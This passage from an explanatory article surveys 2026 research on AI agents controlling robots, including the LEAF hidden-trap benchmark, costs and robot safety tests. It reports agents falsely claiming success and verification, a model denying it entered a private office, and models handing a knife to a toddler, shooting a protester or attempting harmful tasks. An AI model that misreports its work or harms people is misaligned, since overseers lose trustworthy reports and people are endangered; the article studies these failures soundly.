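*Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (Zhang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) divides this loop among several AI agents that plan, write code, check each step and diagnose failures. Before they receive a task, the agents practise in simulation on tasks they set themselves, favouring unfamiliar combinations of object and skill that they expect to manage about half the time. They save working code as reusable functions. In later plans they give priority to functions that keep succeeding and drop those that keep failing, and every five rounds an agent merges near-duplicates. Digital's engineers had to do this kind of upkeep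 on XCON themselves.

On LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark older than *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, the system succeeded in 43.8 per cent of attempts, compared with 23.2 per cent for a single coding agent that had not practised and 12.8 per cent for $\pi_{0.5}$. On a second set of simulated tasks, the practised system succeeded in 38.0 per cent of attempts and the single agent in 21.0 per cent. The saved functions also raised another agent's success rate on a real robot by 8.8 percentage points. Practice helped, but the system still failed in more than half of its attempts on both sets of simulated tasks.

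These systems usually leave the fastest decisions to other software. The AI company Anthropic reported in July 2026 that language models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly, but can complete real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervise a pretrained controller. It found that they could not control a humanoid without such a controller. An agent that took two seconds to respond could never balance the one-metre stick described earlier, because the stick's lean grows about 23-fold every second.

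### Tasks with a hidden trap

*LEAF* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can handle a problem nobody has told them about. It introduces 40 simulated tasks for a robot arm, each with at least one trap that defeats the obvious approach. In one task, a key turns in only one direction, so an agent that tries the wrong way has to work out that it should reverse rather than push harder. For each of three versions of every task, a scripted program written with knowledge of the trap completed the task, and one written without that knowledge failed.

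The agents saw two camera views and the arm's position. They could move the gripper, inspect images and run their own analysis code, but they learned whether they had succeeded only after they declared the attempt finished or ran out of time or commands. They had up to three attempts. In most tasks, the simulator reset the scene after a failure, which a person would have to do in a real home.

GPT-6 Astra had the highest success rate, at 50.0 per cent on the first attempt and 86.7 per cent within three. Claude Opus 5.5 was close behind, at 47.5 and 82.5 per cent. Weaker models did much worse. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, reached 7.5 and 24.2 per cent.

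The team also gave extra training to two VLAs and two world-action models, which learn to predict how a scene will change as well as how to act. They used 511 successful runs from other versions of the same tasks, then tested the four policies on 31 versions that they had held back. The best one succeeded on 5 of the 31 first attempts, or 16.1 per cent. The table compares first attempts by type of trap, using whichever of the four policies did best in each row:

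| Type of trap | Example | GPT-6 Astra | Best fine-tuned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty positioning | The gripper stops to one side of its target | 88.9% | Not tested |
| Disturbed scene | Lifting one item knocks another off a tray | 70.0% | 10.0% |
| Obvious method blocked | A card is too thin to pinch while it lies flat | 91.7% | 50.0% |
| Misleading shape | A nearly invisible lid covers a box | 20.0% | 20.0% |
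| Misleading physics | A hidden weight makes a bar tilt | 33.3% | 8.3% |
| Three traps in one task | A bad grasp, a thin card and an unbalanced tray | 27.8% | Not tested |

GPT-6 Astra succeeded in about half of its first attempts on the four types of trap that both groups faced, so the different mix of tasks does not explain its lead. It did not lead on misleading shapes, although 20 per cent for a fine-tuned policy is only one success in five trials. The fine-tuned policies had trained only on successful runs, and including failures might have improved their recovery.

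On the tasks that reset after a failure, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 45 per cent of first attempts. Retries raised the total to 62 per cent when each went to a fresh agent with no record of earlier attempts, and to 86 per cent when the record was kept, so luck alone does not explain the gain from retrying.

### Why first attempts fail

The leading models could often carry out a repair but could not work out what was wrong. To separate the two, Xie and colleagues gave fresh agents the records of failed first attempts on eight tasks and varied what else they told them:

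| Model | Told only that the attempt failed | Also told the hidden cause | Also told how to fix it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43% | 93% | 83% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29% | 71% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28% | 61% | 58% |

Each figure comes from 28 to 36 runs, so the small differences between the last two columns could be due to chance. The gain from knowing the cause is large for all three models. Sonnet scored lower partly because it handled the object less reliably, holding it on the first grasp only 30 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for Opus.

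Without that information, agents often changed the wrong thing. In one task, a card with a hidden weight at one end lay on a shelf. After the card tipped off the shelf heavy end first, GPT-6 Astra and Opus slid the same end out again in 10 of 11 retries. When the two models missed the cause of a failure, they blamed a slip in 51 per cent of attempts and adjusted speed, force or distance.

Agents also reported success when they had failed. On two tasks where failure was hard to see, they did so after 85 per cent of failed attempts. In one of these tasks, a clear lid covered the box where the robot had to put two blue cubes. The gripper stopped about 2 centimetres too high, and Opus concluded that the cube had reached the bottom of the box. It later reported that it had verified the cubes' positions, although both cubes lay on the lid. No agent removed the lid in any of 36 attempts.

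Prompting Opus to check every condition of the goal raised its success on such failures only from 0 to 13 per cent, because the lid was almost invisible and looking again revealed little. A fresh agent that knew about the lid lowered the closed gripper slowly, felt the obstruction, pushed the lid aside and put the cubes in the box.

Five general written rules, none specific to a lid, a card or any other particular trap, helped more. Under these rules, the agent had to make a small reversible test before any action it could not undo, recheck earlier steps, change a major choice after each failure, check before declaring success, and treat unexpected contact as evidence of a mistaken belief. With the rules, GPT-6.1-Sol's success within three attempts rose from 75.0 to 90.0 per cent. Its first-attempt rate rose only from 47.5 to 52.5 per cent, which could be due to chance.

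### Cost and results on real robots

GPT-6 Astra used an average of 4.3 million tokens (the small units of text and image data that a model processes) per LEAF task, counting all attempts and material it had already processed. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash used 23.3 million and succeeded far less often. Xie and colleagues note that agents' response time also limits their use in fast-moving tasks.

Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, published by the data company Toloka, reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 90 per cent of attempts at a hard object-selection test when it guided a real two-armed robot from camera images. A conventional control program succeeded in 30 per cent. Each attempt cost about $5, and the team had to adjust for the model's slow responses.

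The same model succeeded in only 25 per cent of attempts at an easier test when it had to use text descriptions to choose from a fixed menu of prewritten movements. The menu may have lacked the right movement, or the descriptions may have left out details visible in the images.

At $5 a job, a robot that does 1,000 jobs a day would cost $5,000 a day to run. If a conventional program or a learned policy did the routine jobs and called the agent for one in a hundred, the daily cost would fall to $50. The agent would do part of the work of the operator who rescues a stopped robot, but the system would still need a way to recognise which job has gone wrong.

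### Safe answers and unsafe actions

An agent can know a rule and still break it when it controls a robot. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models on six everyday scenarios, first as written questions and then as simulations in which the model controlled a robot. The models nearly always answered the written questions safely and honestly, but in the simulations they often misunderstood their surroundings. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a knife to a toddler in 30 of 100 runs. Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office in 62 of 100 runs, although it knew or suspected that it had.

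The scenarios were designed to expose failures, so these figures are not estimates of how often they would happen in a home. They do show that a written test can miss a serious problem. A hand-coded rule against giving knives to children would have the same recognition problem. Better vision alone would not fix the false denials, which were a failure of honesty.

Unexpected events can also lead a model to act in ways its operator never intended. In *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun*, Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026) put models in control of a simulated delivery robot that had a gun among its tools. In 21 of 30 runs, GPT-5.6 shot a protester who was blocking a warehouse entrance, while three newer models never shot anyone. An engineer could prevent such shootings by disconnecting the gun, a limit that doesn't depend on understanding the scene.

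Tests on physical robots suggest that refusals alone are not enough. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the RoboHarm benchmark tested whether two general-purpose models and a VLA would carry out five dangerous tasks with real robot arms. The models explicitly refused in 22 of 300 trials, and 20 of those refusals came from one model on one task. Popular AI argues that the machines themselves need limits. A cap on speed and force near people could reduce the harm from a stabbing motion, but it would not stop a robot from poisoning a drink, because pouring takes little force.

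### What cheap code changes

AI models weaken the argument that hand-coding takes too much labour. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.7, working alone, was about 20 times faster than the fastest human team at a set of tasks with a robot dog. The models still struggled to move a beach ball precisely, and none of the tasks required developing low-level motor control. But for code that connects sensors, existing controllers and a plan, programming time is no longer a strong reason to avoid coding another edge case.

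An agent also avoids much of the problem of combinations, because it can write code for the wet floor and low battery it currently faces without anyone having prepared for the other million combinations. In the tests with hidden causes, Opus did at least as well when it knew only the cause as when it also had repair instructions. An engineer who understands a failure may therefore only need to explain it in one sentence, without writing a response to it.

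That still doesn't help the robot when nobody understands the failure yet. The clear lid was simple and easy to remove, but no agent tried removing it in 36 attempts, so faster programming would not have helped. A robot can recover from this kind of mistake with cubes, but if it is just as confident and wrong about a gas valve or a patient's grip, it could injure someone before it makes a second attempt.

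Code that an AI model writes during a task also loses some of the usual advantages of code. Engineers can read and test an ordinary program before release, and it normally responds the same way to the same inputs. When Xie and colleagues repeated runs from the same failed attempts with the same information, the outcome, success or failure, matched in 90 per cent of pairs of runs for Opus and 72 per cent for Sonnet. A safety filter can check each movement whoever wrote the code, within the limits of the filter's model and sensors.

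Saving successful code, as Zhang and colleagues' system does, lets engineers test a function in simulation before the robot uses it again. They can also freeze the library of saved functions between releases, just as they freeze a policy's weights. But the first time a new problem appears, the robot has to run code that nobody has tested on that problem.
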